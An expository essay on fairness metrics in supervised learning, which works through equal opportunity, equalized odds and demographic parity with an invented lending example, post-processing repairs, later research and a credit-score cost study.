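# Equality of opportunity in supervised learning, and whether fairness metrics can stand in for moral judgement

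## How a classifier's errors are counted and compared between groups

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to let statistical models make, or help make, decisions about people. Banks use such models to choose borrowers, employers to sort applications, and American courts to estimate who will commit another crime. Much of the field works with fairness metrics, which are statistics of these decisions computed separately for each group, such as men and women. Proponents of a metric offer its equality across groups as a test of fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed one of the best-known tests in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The weaker form of their test covers only people with a favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay, and requires that the same share of them be accepted in every group. They named this form "equal opportunity", a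 name it shares with an old political ideal. Reuben Binns and others have replied that egalitarians disagree about what equality demands, so choosing a metric means taking a side in that disagreement.

### From past cases to a decision

Supervised learning uses past cases with known results to predict the results of new ones. For example, a bank gathers records of earlier borrowers' incomes, debts and whether they repaid their loans. An algorithm searches these records for a rule that predicts repayment from the other information, and the bank applies the rule to new applicants. The result being predicted is called the target, written Y. Here Y = 1 means that a borrower repays and Y = 0 means that they default. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, warn that models built to find defaulters usually count a default as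 the "positive" case instead, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives.

Most models give each applicant a score, in the simplest case an estimate of the chance that Y = 1, and the bank approves everyone whose score is above a threshold. The decision to approve or reject is written Ŷ. The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. A lender that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even on applicants with a 75% chance of repaying, so it has no commercial reason to approve anyone with a lower chance. Raising the threshold rejects more future defaulters but also more people who would have repaid. No threshold eliminates both kinds of mistake unless the score perfectly separates people who will default from people who will repay.

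The protected attribute is the trait, such as race or sex, that defines the groups whose treatment is compared. Technical papers write it as A, which is unrelated to group A in the example below. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1.

### The lending example

Take an invented bank that receives 1,200 applications from each of two groups. The table includes something that real banks never see, namely what the refused applicants would have done with the money. (When Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025), in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, studied an American online lending platform, they had repayment records only for the loans that the platform had funded.)

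| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 900 | 600 |
| of whom approved | 810 | 420 |
| of whom refused | 90 | 180 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 300 | 600 |
| of whom approved | 120 | 120 |
| of whom refused | 180 | 480 |

These counts yield every measure that the argument needs.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 900 / 1,200 = 75% | 600 / 1,200 = 50% |
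| Approval rate | 930 / 1,200 = 77.5% | 540 / 1,200 = 45% |
| True positive rate | 810 / 900 = 90% | 420 / 600 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 120 / 300 = 40% | 120 / 600 = 20% |
| Repayment among the approved | 810 / 930 = 87.1% | 420 / 540 = 77.8% |

The true positive rate is the share of people who get a loan among those who would repay it. The false positive rate is the share who get a loan among those who would default. The last row gives the share who repay among those who get a loan.

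The bank fails all four fairness metrics that correspond to these comparisons. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates between groups, and equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. Equalized odds, the stricter test of Hardt and colleagues, requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Predictive parity requires equal repayment rates among approved applicants.

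The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait divided by the number who lack it. Hardt and colleagues define it this way, as does the technical literature generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides by everyone predicted to have the trait, which gives the share of yeses that are wrong. The two measures are easy to confuse. In the example, the bank makes 120 bad loans in each group, but the choice of denominator determines which group it seems to treat more generously. The share of yeses that are wrong is 12.9% in group A (120 of 930) and 22.2% in group B (120 of 540), while the false positive rate is 40% in A and 20% in B.

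Overall accuracy is even less informative. The bank decides correctly for 82.5% of group A and 75% of group B, but those figures do not show that the whole difference comes from creditworthy people the bank turned away, 90 in A and 180 in B.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", the removal of group membership from the data so that the model cannot take it into account, because of redundant encodings, meaning other features that can predict the attribute. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One visit is very weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history can be much stronger evidence. If the attribute helped to predict the target, a model trained without it will tend to reconstruct it from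 such features and make nearly the same decisions.

Even ordinary credit data can help predict characteristics that have been left out of it. Gillis (2022) took mortgage data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, removed each applicant's age, and tried to predict whether it was above or below the local median. Gillis then did the same for marital status. The measure of success was the chance that a randomly drawn member of one category gets a higher score than a randomly drawn member of the other, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. This chance was 0.84 for age and 0.9 for marital status. Gillis regards these figures as a lower bound, since the variables were mostly traditional ones and online lenders now hold much richer data.

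Free text is even harder to clean. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave 18 language models résumés without names and found that the models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages that candidates listed, and that they favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave every candidate the same language entry, and their models still recovered the intended background about three times in four, from sentences about community work and interests. Yet they could detect no effect on the screening decisions, where any common difference between minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. So a redundant encoding does not prove that a model acts on it. The danger is greatest where the attribute carries information about the target that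 the other features lack, as it may well do in the lending example, where the base rates are 75% and 50%.

Deleting race and gender from a model's inputs can also introduce errors. Coots and colleagues trained two models on roughly 80,000 of the platform's loans, one with estimates of race and gender among its inputs and one without. The blind model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. The platform's returns fit this pattern. It earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups compared, and 9.1% on loans to women, against 8.3% for men. Leaving out race and gender seems to have favoured Black borrowers and men, and to have cost women money. The platform withheld its own risk score, however, so the blind model is a reconstruction. Gillis describes how such errors can arise. Suppose that the number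 of children an applicant has predicts default only among white applicants. A model without race as an input has to give that number the same weight for everybody, and the larger group will determine that weight.

Adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but American fair lending law forbids it. That law has prohibited both decisions based on a protected characteristic (disparate treatment) and neutral practices with unequal effects that creditworthiness cannot justify (disparate impact). Enforcement against disparate impact has shrunk. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had joined other federal agencies in dropping such claims. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reported in October that two organisations had sued over the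 narrowing of the credit rules.

A more practical difficulty is that filling in the tables above requires knowing who belongs to which group. Lenders of the kind that Coots and colleagues studied may not collect that information, so the platform estimated race from surnames and places of residence. Checking the blind model therefore relied on the same kind of correlation between race and other data that makes blindness ineffective.

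### Demographic parity and the case against it

If hiding the group from the model achieves little, one can look at the results instead. Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity or independence, requires that

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 0} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 1},

or in words, that each group gets a yes at the same rate. The target does not appear in the formula. In the example group B's approval rate is 58% of group A's. Many practitioners would set that figure against the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 80% counts as initial evidence of discrimination. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a software library for such measurements, objects that the rule comes from American federal employment law and has no validity outside it. Even there a breach does not settle the case, since a causal link to the alleged discrimination still needs proof.

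Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity for two reasons, both of which they trace to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) sums up these objections by calling demographic parity both too weak and too strong.

Demographic parity is too weak because it allows a classifier to select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose the bank picks 600 people from group A, all of whom will repay, and draws 600 names from group B by lot. Both groups now have an approval rate of 50%. But about half of the borrowers from B will default and none of those from A, and the bank will have a record that seems to justify turning B away next time. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They mention firms that invite enough minority candidates to interview to satisfy an audit but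 take less care to invite the best ones. This can happen without ill will, since a model with little training data on one group may select badly there. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, give an extreme example with two groups of four people, each with two qualified members. Their classifier is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other, and it satisfies demographic parity exactly.

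This is a sound argument against treating equal approval rates as proof of fairness, but it applies to equal opportunity as well as demographic parity. If the bank approves 450 of the 900 good payers in group A and none of the defaulters, and again picks half of group B at random, the true positive rate is 50% in both groups. The bank then satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because its false positive rate is zero in A and 50% in B.

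Demographic parity is too strong because it can forbid a perfect predictor. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 900 people in group A and 600 in group B, or 75% and 50%, and would fail the test. To pass, the bank would have to make mistakes deliberately. If it approves n people in each group, with n from 600 to 900, it has to refuse at least 900 − n good payers in A and accept at least n − 600 defaulters in B. These minimums add up to 300 errors for any n in that range, and the total is larger outside it. Hardt and colleagues think that a predictor which merely matches the actual outcome can hardly count as discriminatory, and that a test which excludes it must be wrong.

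The perfect predictor counts against demographic parity only if one already accepts that Y identifies the people who ought to get a yes. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity when flawed or biased measurement has made Y unreliable, and Fairlearn adds cases in which the record is accurate but the circumstances behind it are unjust. If group B's base rate of 50% were the product of mistreatment, the 300 "mistakes" might look more like redress. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) examines the moral reasons for enforcing demographic parity.

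Hardt and colleagues do accept it, at least as a working assumption, and so compare people who share the same outcome. On that comparison group B has grounds for complaint, because the bank refuses 30% of its creditworthy applicants and only 10% of those in group A. A loan officer could reply from the same table that borrowers from B default more often, so the bank has hardly been too strict with them. Both sides have their arithmetic right. A similar dispute over COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, prompted much of the research in this field. Hardt and colleagues call measures like theirs "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of target, group and prediction, and not on what the features mean or what caused them. The table does not show why fewer people in B would repay, or how a refusal affects the person refused. This leaves open how much moral weight an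 equality between such numbers can carry.

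## Equalized odds and equal opportunity, and how a classifier is made to satisfy them

Hardt and colleagues proposed both the two criteria and a method for meeting them. The method is also relevant to the moral question, because it shows what a bank would have to do to its applicants to make its error rates equal.

### The two definitions

A decision Ŷ satisfies equalized odds if it is independent of the protected attribute A conditional on the outcome Y. Suppose someone already knows that an applicant would repay. Learning the applicant's group should then give no further help in guessing the bank's answer, and the same should hold for an applicant who would default. With two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, the condition is a pair of equations:

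Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y}, for y = 1 and for y = 0.

The equation for y = 1 equalizes the true positive rates, and the equation for y = 0 equalizes the false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the first equation, which suits cases where Y = 1 is what Hardt and colleagues call the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion.

A perfect predictor passes both tests. If Ŷ = Y, the bank approves every repayer and refuses every defaulter, so the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in each group, whatever the base rates. In the lending example, however, this predictor violates demographic parity.

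Useless classifiers can also satisfy the criterion. A bank that approves everyone, approves nobody, or tosses the same coin for each applicant has equal error rates across groups. The task is therefore to find the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the criterion. In what follows, refusing an applicant who would repay and approving one who would default each count as one error.

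### Repairing yes-or-no decisions

Hardt and colleagues adjust the output of a model after it has been trained, a method called post-processing. They replace the old decision Ŷ with a derived predictor Ỹ, which may depend only on the old decision, the applicant's group and chance. The bank needs past cases with recorded outcomes to design Ỹ, but only the old decision and the group to apply it. It can therefore correct the decisions of a model that it bought from someone else and cannot inspect. However, it has to treat the groups differently, which the law may not permit.

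The effect of such a rule is easiest to see on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Group A is the point (0.4, 0.9) and group B is the point (0.2, 0.7). Equalized odds requires the two points to coincide, while equal opportunity requires only that they be at the same height.

The bank can apply four simple rules to a group. Refusing everyone puts the group at (0, 0), and approving everyone puts it at (1, 1). Keeping the old decisions leaves it where it was. Reversing all of them takes group A to (0.6, 0.1) and group B to (0.8, 0.3). If the bank applies one rule to a random half of the group's applicants and another to the rest, the group lands midway between the two rules' points. Mixing all four rules in different proportions can put the group anywhere in the quadrilateral with these points as its corners. Hardt and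 colleagues prove that derived predictors can reach every point in this region and none outside it.

To satisfy equalized odds, the bank has to bring both groups to the same point, which must lie in both regions. It also wants that point as far up and to the left as possible, so that more repayers and fewer defaulters get loans. The upper edge of A's region rises from (0, 0) to (0.4, 0.9), and between those points the true positive rate is 2.25 times the false positive rate. The upper edge of B's region rises from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.7) and then to (1, 1). On the second segment, the true positive rate is 0.625 plus 0.375 times the false positive rate. The two edges meet at (1/3, 3/4).

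Reading the answer off a graph works for two groups and one pair of costs. In general the problem is a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum subject to conditions that are also weighted sums, and standard software solves it quickly. Its four unknowns are the probabilities of a new yes. Let p_A be this probability for members of group A whom the old model accepted and q_A the probability for those whom it refused, with p_B and q_B for group B. The bank has to minimise

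900 × FPR + 1,500 × (1 − TPR),

where 900 and 1,500 are the numbers of defaulters and repayers in the two groups together, subject to

FPR = 0.4 p_A + 0.6 q_A = 0.2 p_B + 0.8 q_B,

TPR = 0.9 p_A + 0.1 q_A = 0.7 p_B + 0.3 q_B.

The solution is p_A = 5/6, q_A = 0, p_B = 1 and q_B = 1/6, so the bank randomly withdraws one in six approvals in group A and randomly reverses one in six refusals in group B. The table gives the average result of these random changes.

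| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 810 | 675 | 420 | 450 |
| Repayers refused | 90 | 225 | 180 | 150 |
| Defaulters approved | 120 | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Defaulters refused | 180 | 200 | 480 | 400 |
| Errors | 210 | 325 | 300 | 350 |

Both groups now have a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of one third, but total errors have risen from 510 to 675. The bank changed 265 decisions, 215 of which had been correct. It had to draw applicants at random because it had kept only a yes or a no for each one and could not tell a weak approval from a strong one. As a result, 135 of the 155 people in group A who lose their loans would have repaid them.

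Equal opportunity gives the bank more freedom because it allows the false positive rates to differ. If both kinds of error count equally, the bank makes the fewest errors, about 663, by withdrawing two in nine approvals in group A, which lowers A's true positive rate to B's 70%. Group B's decisions stay the same, so no one in that group gets an additional loan. Raising group B's rate to 90% instead would require reversing two thirds of its refusals and result in 710 errors.

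### Scores, group thresholds and mixtures

A lender that keeps each applicant's score, written R, can do better than a blind draw. Every threshold t on the score yields a false positive rate and a true positive rate. If the bank lowers the threshold step by step from the top of the scale to the bottom, a group's point travels from (0, 0), where the bank refuses everyone, to (1, 1), where it approves everyone. This path is the group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic):

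C_a(t) = (Pr{R > t | A = a, Y = 0}, Pr{R > t | A = a, Y = 1}).

If a score is unrelated to repayment, its curve is the diagonal, because lowering the threshold admits repayers and defaulters at the same rate. The better a score separates repayers from defaulters, the further its curve bends towards the top left corner.

A score R satisfies equalized odds if it is independent of A given Y. This is the case exactly when the groups have identical ROC curves, meaning that C_0(t) = C_1(t) at every threshold t. Any threshold applied to everyone then produces decisions that satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues distinguish identical curves from "matching" curves, which trace the same path but pass through a given point at different thresholds. For example, a cut-off of 600 in one group might produce the same two error rates as a cut-off of 640 in the other. The bank can then satisfy equalized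 odds without randomizing by applying each group's cut-off to that group, even though the score itself does not satisfy equalized odds.

The curves usually do not coincide. They may cross only at the two ends, or at a point that no lender would choose. The bank can still move a group to a point below its curve by using two thresholds for it. The bank refuses everyone below the lower threshold, approves everyone above the upper one, and decides the cases in between by a weighted coin toss. Hardt and colleagues show that a mixture of two thresholds is always enough. The best points that all groups can reach lie on the lowest of their curves, so at any given false positive rate, every group's true positive rate is limited to what the score can achieve for the group it predicts worst.

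Using the score makes the lottery less arbitrary. In the repair above, an applicant from group A with an excellent record was as likely to lose a loan as one who had barely qualified. With two thresholds, the lottery affects only applicants whose scores fall between them, where the bank was least sure.

Equal opportunity requires no coin toss if the curves are continuous. For any target true positive rate, say 80%, each group has a threshold that exactly 80% of its repayers exceed, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. Because the bank's cost is a convex function of the target, the bank can find the lowest-cost target by comparing the costs of two targets, discarding the part of the range that cannot contain the minimum, and repeating.

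Continuity fails when a score takes only a few values. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example about demographic parity. Everyone in the first group has identical features, and three quarters of them have Y = 1. In one half of the second group, half the people have Y = 1, and in the other half nobody does. A deterministic classifier must treat everyone in the first group the same way, so it can equalise approval rates only by accepting everybody or nobody. Either choice is wrong for half of all people. Accepting a random half of the first group, and the half of the second that includes people with Y = 1, reduces the error rate to 37.5%.

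Agarwal and Deshpande also acknowledge the practical drawback that someone who applies again may get a different answer. A bank could avoid this by making one draw per applicant and storing the result, but it would still be rejecting some applicants at random.

### Why repairing a good score can be enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that, under one condition, a bank could do no better by building the fairness criterion into training than by adjusting a finished model, even though training could use every detail of each application.

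The condition is that the bank has the Bayes optimal regressor,

R* = E[Y | X, A],

which is the true probability that Y = 1 given the group and all the other recorded features X. Proposition 5.2 of their paper then covers any loss function and any oblivious criterion (one that uses only joint statistics). Among all classifiers that satisfy the criterion, including those that make full use of X, at least one of the best can be written as a derived predictor, a function of R*, A and chance alone.

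The proof starts with any classifier f that satisfies the criterion and builds a new one that uses only R* and A. For an applicant from group a with a repayment probability of, say, 80%, the new classifier picks at random another member of group a with the same probability and gives the applicant f's answer for that person's file. Among people in one group who share the same true probability of repaying, the other details in their files carry no information about who will repay, so swapping files cannot change how often repayers or defaulters get a yes. The loss is therefore the same, and any oblivious criterion that f satisfied still holds. The swap can be very unkind to individuals, but oblivious criteria cannot detect this.

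No bank knows R*. Theorem 5.6 covers the realistic case of an estimated score R̂ and bounds the cost of the estimation error. If the loss is bounded (here, between 0 and 1), a predictor Ŷ derived from R̂ can satisfy equalized odds with

E ℓ(Ŷ, Y) ≤ E ℓ(Y*, Y) + 2√2 · d_K(R̂, R*),

where ℓ is the loss and Y* is the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds. The same bound holds for equal opportunity. The term d_K measures how far the estimated score is from the true one. For each group, each outcome and each threshold, compare the share of people whose estimated score is above the threshold with the share whose true probability is above it. The largest of these differences is d_K. If it is 0.01, the repaired classifier makes at most 2.8 percentage points more errors than the best possible one, or about 68 more among the 2,400 applicants of the lending example.

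A small d_K means that each group's estimated ROC curve is close to its true curve, so the region that all groups can reach, and the best point in it, also change little. Because d_K is a maximum over groups, it is large when a score is poor for a small minority, even if the score is excellent for the majority. The theorem gives a good reason to train the most accurate score available and adjust it afterwards. But a bank cannot compute d_K without knowing R*, so it cannot use the theorem to certify that a particular score is accurate enough.

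### When the repair goes badly wrong

Woodworth, Gunasekar, Srebro and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, found cases in which the repaired classifier is no better than a coin toss although an excellent fair classifier exists. In a lending version of their first example, with illustrative numbers, half of all applicants repay. Group membership agrees with the outcome 95% of the time, so 95% of one group repay and 5% of the other. A second feature, perhaps a mark for past payments, agrees with the outcome 90% of the time in both groups.

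A model trained to make the fewest errors will use group membership and ignore the payment mark, because the mark is never strong enough to overturn the prediction based on group. It approves everyone in the first group and no one in the second. The first group is then at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0), and the four-cornered region of each shrinks to the diagonal. The only derived predictors that satisfy equalized odds ignore the applicant, and they are wrong half the time. A predictor that used only the payment mark would also satisfy equalized odds, but would be wrong only 10% of the time.

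This does not contradict Proposition 5.2, because the trained model outputs only a yes or a no, not the probability of repayment. In the first group, applicants with a good payment mark have a 99% chance of repaying and those with a bad mark have a 68% chance. In the second group, the chances are 32% and under 1%. A bank that had these probabilities could set a threshold of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second, and it would then lend to exactly the applicants with a good mark.

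In Woodworth and colleagues' second example, which is harder to avoid, the model does estimate probabilities, but it comes from a restricted class, such as linear models that may use only one feature. The best single feature is group membership, so the score doesn't use the payment mark, and no choice of thresholds can add it back. Since learning from limited data requires restricting the class of models somehow, Woodworth and colleagues conclude that training should take the fairness criterion into account.

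Woodworth and colleagues' own procedure splits the data in two. On the first half, the bank looks for the most accurate model in its class whose error rates are roughly equal across groups. On the second half, it applies the 2016 repair to remove most of the remaining gap. The repair is needed because training searches among so many models that it may find one whose error rates are equal only by chance in that sample. The repair adjusts just four probabilities on fresh data, so it is much less likely to produce such a chance result. It also adds little error once training has narrowed the gaps, since Woodworth and colleagues prove that repairing a yes-or-no classifier raises its error rate by no more than the larger of its two gaps. In the lending example, both gaps are 20 points and the repair adds 6.9 points.

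The procedure comes close to the best that any method could achieve with the same amount of data, but its first step is impractical. Woodworth and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, finding a nearly optimal classifier of this kind takes exponential time in the worst case, even if it only has to do nearly as well as the best fair linear model. They therefore propose a weaker criterion, equalized correlations, which constrains only the covariances of score, group and outcome. The best linear score under this criterion is easy to compute, and a bank can even get it by correcting an ordinary linear score. But a score can satisfy equalized correlations and still have error rates that differ between groups.

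### Exact equality and approximate equality

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (2016) assumes that the bank knows the true error rates. With real samples, exact equality is often impossible or meaningless. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of a sample with two repayers in one group and three in the other. The true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group, and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. Unless the classifier makes some decisions at random, the rates match only if it accepts all the repayers or none of them. Even if the rates matched exactly in a larger sample, they would almost certainly differ in the population.

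Testing for a gap also takes a lot of data, and the amount depends on the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the lending example, that is the defaulters in group A, who make up one eighth of all applicants. According to a formula in the same paper, about 83,000 records would be enough to tell a gap of zero from a gap of ten points with 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, so fewer would probably do, but a bank with 2,400 applicants still has reason to treat the gap it measures as uncertain.

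For these reasons, later work mostly allows error rates to differ by up to some tolerance. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) provides a linear program for this version of equalized odds. Each group gets its own point within its own region, and the points may differ by at most the tolerance in either direction. If the bank in the lending example tolerates a gap of five percentage points, it has to change one in eight of the approvals in A and refusals in B instead of one in six, and total errors fall from 675 to about 634. With scores, a tolerance can also remove the need for randomisation. In an illustration from Cruz and Hardt, strict equality requires randomised decisions for some groups, while a tolerance of five percentage points allows a fixed threshold for every group.

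### Whether the bad cases occur in practice

After 2016, researchers published hundreds of methods meant to improve on the simple repair by changing either the training data or the training itself. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of the comparisons were unfair to the repair. Researchers set it to achieve exact equality while their own methods achieved only approximate equality, which sacrifices less accuracy. They also applied the repair and their own methods to different underlying models, so an apparent advantage in fairness could really be an advantage in accuracy.

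To compare all methods on equal terms, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and chooses new group thresholds solely to maximize accuracy. This reveals how good the underlying score is. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five from the American Community Survey and one on medical spending. On each survey dataset, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and repaired it to meet each level of tolerance. The repaired model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the margin of statistical error. The counterexamples of 2017 did not appear in these data.

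That is strong evidence for tabular data about people, which is what most lenders have. Hardt was defending his own method, but he and Cruz published their code and detailed results. The study did not cover images or text, and it does not show that fairness methods are useless in training. On three of the five survey tasks, the most accurate score came from a model trained with such a method, which Hardt and Cruz then repaired like any other. They suggest that the repair does well because modern methods for tabular data, especially gradient boosting, produce scores close to the true probabilities, the situation Theorem 5.6 describes.

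More recent comparisons mostly agree. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) found that group thresholds clearly outperformed one method of fair training on a standard income dataset, although it measured fairness by comparing approval rates. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested models trained on artificial records generated to protect the privacy of the real people behind them. Repairs made after training reduced the gaps between groups more reliably than interventions made earlier, and the equalized odds repair was one of the two most dependable.

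Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, reports less favourable results from applying the Fairlearn library's threshold repair to eight prediction tasks, including lending, criminal justice and education. Where approval rates had differed by more than 20 points, the repair narrowed the disparity in 9 of 14 combinations of task and model. Where they had differed by less than 5 points, it widened the disparity in 3 of 4. The other five combinations in the first set no longer failed when Narla either left out very small groups or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not seen in training. Both remedies fit the warnings of Woodworth and colleagues about rare groups and fresh data. Identical runs of the software also produced different results, because it chooses randomly between thresholds and no random seed had been fixed.

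### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent theory describes the best classifier under a fairness criterion directly. For equal opportunity, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, start from a rule that approves an applicant when

η · [1 − (λ/π)(g − c)] > α.

η is the applicant's probability of repaying, α is the threshold the lender would use without any fairness criterion, and π is the overall base rate. g is 1 for the favoured group and 0 for the other, c is a constant between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much weight fairness gets. If λ is 0, the lender's ordinary rule is unchanged. If λ and the bracket are both positive, dividing both sides by the bracket gives a higher threshold for the favoured group and a lower one for the other. So the best rule consists of two fixed thresholds, as Hardt and colleagues had found.

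If lenders are not allowed to use group membership in their decisions, the formula replaces g with the probability that a repayer with the applicant's features belongs to the favoured group, so the threshold varies from person to person. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the idea to several protected attributes at once, with a correction that depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group. Such classifiers do not take the protected attributes as inputs but estimate them from other features, so by design they use the redundant encodings that make it ineffective to simply remove those attributes.

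Training a model to follow such a rule is difficult because error counts change in jumps, while the usual algorithms need smooth functions. Programmers therefore replace both the accuracy term and the fairness term with smooth substitutes. Song and colleagues asked when this leads to the right classifier given unlimited data. They found that two substitutes that each look reasonable may not do so when combined, and they give a test for the pair based on the slopes of the functions at zero. Suitable pairs exist for the most common choices, including the logistic loss. Their guarantee assumes that the model can represent any function, so it does not resolve the difficulty with restricted models that Woodworth and colleagues discovered.

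Other recent work also adjusts the classifier after training but gives the bank more control over the adjustment. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, first choose the best pair of error rates for each group from the region under its ROC curve. They then look for the mixture of thresholds that reaches those rates while changing as few of the original decisions as possible, which matters a lot to people who have already been approved. The method can also handle several criteria at once. On COMPAS and census income data, it approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, with few changed decisions and little loss of accuracy. Exact equality on all three is impossible in general, so the strength of this result depends on how large the tolerances are.

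Decisions with more than two possible answers, such as assigning patients to levels of care, need a further extension. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, show that the best fair classifier gives each possible answer a corrected score and picks the answer with the highest score. It may have to choose at random when scores tie. They offer one method for use during training and another for use afterwards, and neither needs the group label when a decision is made. In theory, both approach the same optimum as the amount of data grows.

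## What equal error rates cost, and who pays

Every fix in the lending example added errors. Hardt and colleagues applied their criteria to American credit scores to find out how much profit a lender would lose by making such changes.

### The credit-score study

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" used 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, to compare Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black people. It counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. The paper's hypothetical lender makes money on anyone with more than an 82% chance of not defaulting, so one default costs it the profit on about 4.6 good loans. The 82% comes from a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, a score of 620, at which 18% of people default on at least one account.

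| Policy | Who qualifies | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Each group has its own threshold, at the score where 82% of its members do not default | 100% |
| One threshold | Everyone faces the same threshold, at the score where 82% of all people do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Group thresholds let through the same share of each group's non-defaulters | 92.8% |
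| Equalized odds | Two thresholds per group, with a lottery between them, equalize both error rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Group thresholds let through the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Under the two most profitable policies, black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than non-defaulters in the other groups. Demographic parity reversed the gap. Equal opportunity removed it and reduced profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity.

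These percentages are better evidence for how the policies rank than for how much a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a borrower's accounts because the high rate of such defaults makes the criteria easier to tell apart. At a score of 620, the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2%. The percentages also change with the break-even point.

Equalized odds costs the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity, because the score predicts default better for white people than for the other groups. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to turn away more white defaulters, but equalized odds requires defaulters in every group to have the same chance of getting a loan. As a result, the lender also lends more cautiously under equalized odds, which makes it slightly harder for non-defaulters in all four groups to get a loan.

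### Whether the cost gives lenders a reason to predict better

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender pay for poor prediction. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to study a small group that it predicts badly. It can refuse most of the group and lose little business, while the group's creditworthy members go without loans. Requiring equal error rates is supposed to change this by shifting the cost of poor prediction to the lender, which will then collect better data to reduce it.

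The burden of poor prediction does shift to the lender, but only in part. The effect is strongest under equalized odds, where the burden from a badly predicted group does not shrink with the group's size. Suppose that group B in the lending example had 12 applicants instead of 1,200, with the same error rates. Equal opportunity would add only two errors, since the bank could just approve more people in B. Under equalized odds, all 1,200 applicants in A would have to share B's error rates. The bank would then make the fewest errors by approving everybody, and its total errors would rise from 213 to 306, which gives it a strong reason to learn more about the 12 applicants in B. But applicants bear some of the burden too, like the 135 good payers in group A who lost their loans in the original repair.

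Better data can reduce the cost up to a point. More records and more relevant features may well make a score more accurate for the groups it now predicts badly, and Hardt and colleagues recommend trying this before any repair. Yet nobody can tell from a file who will fall ill or lose a job next year, and a lender learns about repayment only from the people it has lent to. Even if a score had the same ROC curve in both groups, different base rates would make the most profitable point on that curve differ between them, so a gap in true positive rates would remain until prediction was almost perfect.

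Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that the conflict between fairness metrics and profit disappears as profit approaches its maximum. The maximum here has to mean what a lender could earn if it knew who would repay, because the most profitable policy in the credit-score study was far from equal opportunity. Kasy finds the lack of conflict suspicious because it suggests that the metrics reflect the decision maker's interests. In one of Kasy's examples, a company promotes the employees it expects to be most profitable and passes over two Black employees because it predicts that they will have children or elderly relatives to look after. Better data would make such predictions more accurate without helping the employees it passes over.

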